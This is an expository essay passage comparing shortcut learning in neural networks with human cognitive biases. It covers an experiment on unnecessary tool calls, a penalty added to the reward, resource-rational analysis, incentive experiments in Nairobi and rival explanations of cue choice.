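| Instruction about answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The model had learned to search partly because of the cue. It formed this habit only for search, the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. In other experiments, the team added programming cues to the mathematical questions, and these caused little unnecessary use of Python. The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the programming cues appeared on the factual questions instead, they raised the search rate on mathematical problems by at most 3.5 points.

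A person who searched the web before every sum would be wasting their own time. The model had no comparable reason to stop, because its reward depended only on the final answer. It could search, ignore the results and still get full marks. The team therefore changed the reward to

$$\text{reward} = r - 0.5\,u$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $u$ is the number of unnecessary tool calls. Two unnecessary calls now cancel out a correct answer. This almost eliminated the searches, and accuracy on the mathematical problems stayed about the same or improved.

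The team ran each experiment only once, with an artificial cue that appeared on every factual question. When they weakened the link between the answer-format cue and the factual questions to 80%, the habit persisted, but it largely disappeared at 70% and below. The penalty depends on knowing which calls are unnecessary. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged every call during training, so preventing the wasted searches required extra computation.

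## One account of cost for both, and its rivals

The reward that ended the unnecessary web searches subtracted a price for each one. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose that human thinking makes a similar trade. Among the procedures a mind can run, they expect people to use the one with the highest expected reward minus expected cost:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\,\big(E[\text{reward}(h)] - E[\text{cost}(h)]\big)$$

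Here $H$ is the set of procedures a particular brain can carry out. The brain builds them from a limited stock of basic operations, which might include counting and recalling a fact but not applying Bayes' rule. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention, so a minute of thought has a higher cost on a busy day.

Working out the best procedure would itself take a lot of thought, and Lieder and Griffiths don't claim that people do it. They believe that evolution, childhood and learning have already given people good procedures for most situations, so a person only has to apply them. These procedures suit the situations that people and their ancestors have met and may do badly in others.

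### Two cues with different prices

Suppose one cue is right 90% of the time and costs 0.08 to use, while an easier cue is right 85% of the time and costs 0.01. If a right answer earns 1, the easier cue is worth more on average, at 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84 against 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. If a right answer earns 2, the more accurate cue is worth more, at 1.72 against 1.69. The two are worth the same at a reward of 1.4, where the gain from extra accuracy (0.05 × 1.4) equals the extra cost (0.07).

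A static network does the same amount of computation whichever cue it uses, so it should use the more reliable cue whatever the reward. Hermann and colleagues' networks often relied on the less reliable cue when it was easier to extract. They couldn't have saved computation by using that cue, but they might have favored it because the more reliable one was harder to learn.

The objective can include learning as a one-time cost. Suppose a right answer earns 1, both cues cost the same to use, and the better cue costs 100 more to learn. The better cue earns 0.05 more per use on average, so it makes up the extra learning cost after 2,000 uses. Someone who wants to sort a million photographs should therefore learn the better cue.

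Gradient descent does not include this calculation. An ordinary loss function contains no information about how often people will use the network or whether the easy cue will still work when they do, so the network can end up relying on that cue even if its owner would have paid for more training. Relying on the easy cue is sensible only when examples are scarce, as in Marty and colleagues' comparison of simple and complex rules.

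The objective fits some networks better than it fits an ordinary image classifier, because their use of inputs or computation adds to a penalty or a token count. Löwe and colleagues penalized their gates for each input that influenced the answer, and reasoning models use tokens as they reason.

### Paying people to think harder

If people take shortcuts to save effort, higher stakes should make them take fewer. Some evidence supports this. Suppose one option wins on 70% of trials and another wins on the other 30%. People who choose between them repeatedly tend to pick the first about 70% of the time, so they win on about 58% of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), whereas always picking the first would win on 70%.

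A model that Lieder and Griffiths review explains this by assuming that people imagine the outcome a few times before they choose. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining, the best policy is to imagine the outcome once, which produces exactly this matching. When more is at stake, the best policy is to imagine the outcome more often. In experiments, people do move towards always picking the better option as the money increases.

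In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of much larger rewards on four well-known mistakes. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer more than a month's income. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of a different type with a possible bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month.

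One type came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Another type was the Wason card task, which used either arbitrary cards or drinkers in a bar.

A third type required people to combine evidence with a base rate, which is how common something is to begin with. In one question, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

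$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 7.8\%$$

People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. An easier version gave the same information as counts of women, with a diagram.

The table compares the large bonus with the small one. Its last column gives the largest improvement compatible with the data, using a 95% confidence interval.

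| Task | Right with small bonus | Extra time with large bonus | Change in right answers | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | 35% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 47% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, as numbers of women | 25% | 52% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card task, arbitrary rule | 19% | 30% | −5 points | 3 points |
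| Card task, drinking rule | 59% | 28% | +3 points | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The large bonus made students work 39% longer on average across all the tasks, but they still got most of the harder questions wrong. A group of 68 researchers and students who knew the field had predicted that performance would improve by about a quarter.

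The fourth mistake was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Students produced a number from their phone number and year of birth. They then said whether light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the time. For every extra minute in the irrelevant number, estimates rose by 0.49 minutes with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one.

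This result counts directly against one resource-rational model. Lieder, Griffiths and two others explained anchoring as a sensible decision to stop adjusting a first guess when further adjustment isn't worth the effort. Enke and colleagues reject the model because it predicts less anchoring when more money is at stake.

### Prices and limits

One reply is that people are limited by what they are able to do, as well as by the effort it takes. A student who has no workable method for combining a base rate with a test result cannot get one by thinking for a few more minutes. In terms of the objective, the better procedure isn't in $H$, so a larger reward makes no difference.

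The size of the bonus supports this reply. Only one of the two questions, chosen at random, determined the payment, so a right answer was worth 6,500 shillings on average. Suppose a student could have raised their chance of a right answer from 10% to 60% by thinking harder. This would have raised their expected payment by 3,250 shillings, over a quarter of a month's income. If effort were the only obstacle, a student who turned this down would have to prefer losing that much money to thinking for a few more minutes, which is hard to believe.

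Enke and colleagues similarly think the students lacked "the right way of looking at the problem". The Cognitive Reflection Test may have been an exception because its tempting answers are easy to check. Anyone who adds a ball at 10 to a bat at 110 can see that the total is wrong. This contrast between tasks is tentative, though, because scores on the easier versions of the base-rate and card tasks might have improved just as much.

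A second explanation is that students thought they were already right. On a scale from 0 to 7, their average confidence was 6.2 on both the reflection questions and the card task. Someone who feels almost certain expects to gain little from checking, however large the bonus. Not checking would then be a reasonable response to a mistaken belief about the reward for checking, and the experiment can't fully separate this explanation from a lack of ability.

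Making a task easier is a better test of a capacity limit than paying participants more. Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin give an example in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' article. Young children often fail to combine what they have learned with uncertain evidence from their senses, and some researchers had concluded that they lack the ability. In a simpler task, children aged six and seven combined the two as well as adults did. Their failures in harder tasks probably came from other demands, such as keeping several things in mind.

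The same distinction applies to the people who failed to learn the colour of one segment. A larger bonus didn't help them, but the increase was only £1. If memory was the obstacle, a display that kept earlier pictures in view should help them more than any bonus.

### Quick answers to common questions

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) connects human mistakes to neural networks more directly. It starts from two mistakes that seem to contradict each other. People sometimes neglect the base rate, as in the mammogram question, and sometimes give it too much weight and the evidence too little.

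The theory is that the brain doesn't work out each answer from scratch. It has a network that takes in a question and quickly returns a set of probabilities, and experience trains this network to be as accurate as possible on average:

$$\text{average error} = \sum_q P(q) \times \text{error}(q)$$

Here $P(q)$ is how often question $q$ comes up. If one kind of question comes up 95% of the time and another 5%, an improvement on the first lowers the average 19 times as much as an equal improvement on the second. A network with limited capacity will therefore become good at common questions and stay poor at rare ones. For the same reason, the Waterbirds network did badly on waterbirds on land but still had high average accuracy.

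This can produce both mistakes. A person's network can do well by ignoring base rates if the evidence they meet is usually decisive, or by staying close to the base rate if the evidence is usually weak. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the idea by changing which questions people met, and could push people towards either mistake. Because the experimenters caused the errors by changing people's experience, this is stronger evidence than showing that a model reproduces known errors. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that the theory also explains belief bias.

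Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, calls the underlying idea amortization, which means saving effort by reusing earlier computations. This reuse leads to errors when a new question differs from past ones, and a network's shortcut fails under the same condition. Amortization also links the two kinds of cost, because the brain spends effort learning the quick procedure once and then saves effort every time it uses it.

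If people had only this quick network, more time or money would not change their answers, much as more time doesn't help a static image classifier. But people can also reason slowly in some tasks, and the theory doesn't specify when they do. The evidence shows that experience shapes these errors, but not that the brain contains such a network.

### Limits that bind people and machines differently

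In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Griffiths discusses how people and machines differ, and derives many features of human intelligence from limits on time, computation and communication. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to think with, and they can share what they know only through slow channels such as speech.

These limits bind machines less tightly than people. Developers can choose how much data a network learns from, which is largely fixed for a person, and can train it on more examples than anyone could see in a lifetime. They can also run it on more processors and copy its weights to another machine in minutes. Machines can still face human limits, for example when a program has to run on a camera trap's battery.

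This difference suggests that people should have strong expectations about which features matter, because they have to learn from few examples. A preference for shape could be one of these expectations. A network with plenty of data needs them less, but more data removes a shortcut only if it includes exceptions to it. A network trained on a million more pictures with every star in the top right or bottom left would still learn to use position.

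Limits on a learner can also lead to a better rule, which an account based only on saving effort might miss. Bejjanki and Aslin describe a 1993 experiment in which networks that started with restricted resources learned grammar better than unrestricted ones, because the restriction kept them from searching for complex patterns too early. The networks that began with an infant's blurred view of the world benefited similarly.

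### Explanations that don't need costs

Different training data could explain much of the gap without invoking effort. People and networks may each be making good use of the cues in their own experience. Lieder and Griffiths describe similar explanations of human errors such as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. On these accounts, people reason well for their usual surroundings but make errors in the laboratory because conditions there are different.

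This explanation gains support whenever new training data change which feature a network relies on, as happened with texture. It explains less well why some networks, such as Shah and colleagues', ignore a perfect predictor in their own training data. That behavior must come from something about how networks learn.

People and networks may also have different objectives. A classifier's training rewards only the right label, while a person uses vision to grasp a cup, avoid a car and recognise a friend. Shape matters for all of these, so people would have reason to attend to it even if texture were just as good for naming things. People may also pursue goals that an experimenter didn't intend, such as deciding whether to believe an argument's conclusion when asked to judge its logic.

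Changing the training objective made Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network much more accurate on its worst group. But the objective can't explain why networks rely on colour rather than shape when both predict the label perfectly, because both cues would satisfy it equally well.

The most sceptical explanation is that the tests aren't comparable. Kim et al. changed the measured shape bias of the same networks by restricting which labels the networks could give. Some reported differences between people and networks may therefore come from differences between the tests. Researchers can retrain a network and inspect its weights, but psychologists can't do this with people, so they depend heavily on such tests.

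This objection is strong for particular scores, but it can't account for everything, because radiologists and networks still differed when Makino and colleagues tested them on the same blurred mammograms.

### Varying data, stakes and time

These explanations overlap, and more than one could be true of the same task. But they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing.

| Explanation | New training data | Higher stakes | More time per question |
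|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of use | the better cue wins if its advantage grows enough | people switch to the better cue | people switch if time was the main cost |
| Limited capacity | helps if practice makes the method easier | more effort, few better answers | helps only if speed was the limit |
| Cost of learning | more examples or exceptions change the cue | no change once learning is over | no change once learning is over |
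| Different training data | people and networks choose alike after the same experience | no change | no change |
| Different objectives | a gap remains after the same experience | changes only if the reward alters which errors matter | no change |
| Tests that aren't comparable | a gap remains until the tests match | no consistent effect | the gap shrinks if the test had rushed people |

Stakes mean something different for a network. Doubling the loss on every example doubles every gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the step size in ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't change which weights give the lowest loss. Stakes matter only if the loss also contains a cost. Suppose training minimises error $E$ plus a penalty $\lambda C$. Doubling the importance of errors gives

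$$2E + \lambda C = 2\left(E + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,C\right)$$

which amounts to halving the penalty. Raising the stakes could then change which cue the network uses, as in the example with two priced cues.

The clearest evidence for a cost of use in people comes from time pressure, since hurried people judge arguments more by whether the conclusion is believable. The results on stakes are mixed, and errors on the base-rate and card tasks look more like the result of a capacity limit. For trained image networks, the evidence favours explanations based on learning costs and training data. These are hard to separate because both predict that new data will change which cue the network uses.

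Giving people and networks the same new task should help to distinguish between the rival explanations. People and networks still learned different cues from Malhotra and colleagues' made-up objects, but a weaker form of the data explanation remains possible because the adults brought earlier experience to the task.

### Costs fitted after the fact

Critics can object that a theory with adjustable costs explains anything. In the worked example, at a reward of 1, a cost difference of more than 0.05 explains why someone uses the easy cue, and a smaller difference explains why they use the better one. A theorist can also attribute people's behavior to a capacity limit when money doesn't change it, and to a cost when money does.

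Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make a version of this charge in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They object that the cost changes with the subject, from time in studies of decisions to storage in studies of memory and the number of variables in studies of reasoning. They warn that this could lead to "just-so" theorizing, and propose using the same limit everywhere, the amount of information a system can carry.

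Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that revising assumed costs to fit the data can uncover real limits but can also make irrational behaviour look rational. They recommend measuring the limits separately and judging a model by its predictions about behaviour it wasn't designed to explain. They admit that the limits are still difficult to measure.

Fixing the costs in advance makes the theory testable. It would be contradicted if someone used the better cue at a reward of 1 but the easy cue at a reward of 2, because no fixed pair of costs allows both choices. The theory has also made at least one successful prediction. A program searched for the best way to choose between bets when looking up each possible payoff took effort. When the stakes were low and one outcome was very likely, it found a method that researchers hadn't described before. The method checks only the payoffs for that outcome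 and takes the first bet that pays enough. In a later experiment, people used this method in the situations where the theory predicts it.

Costs are easier to measure in networks than in people. Researchers can count the operations a network performs and the examples it needs to learn each feature alone. Marty and colleagues counted the examples before predicting which feature their networks would use when both were available, so they couldn't adjust the costs to fit the choice. An equivalent test in people would measure how long they take to learn and use each of two cues on its own, then predict which cue they follow when the two conflict.
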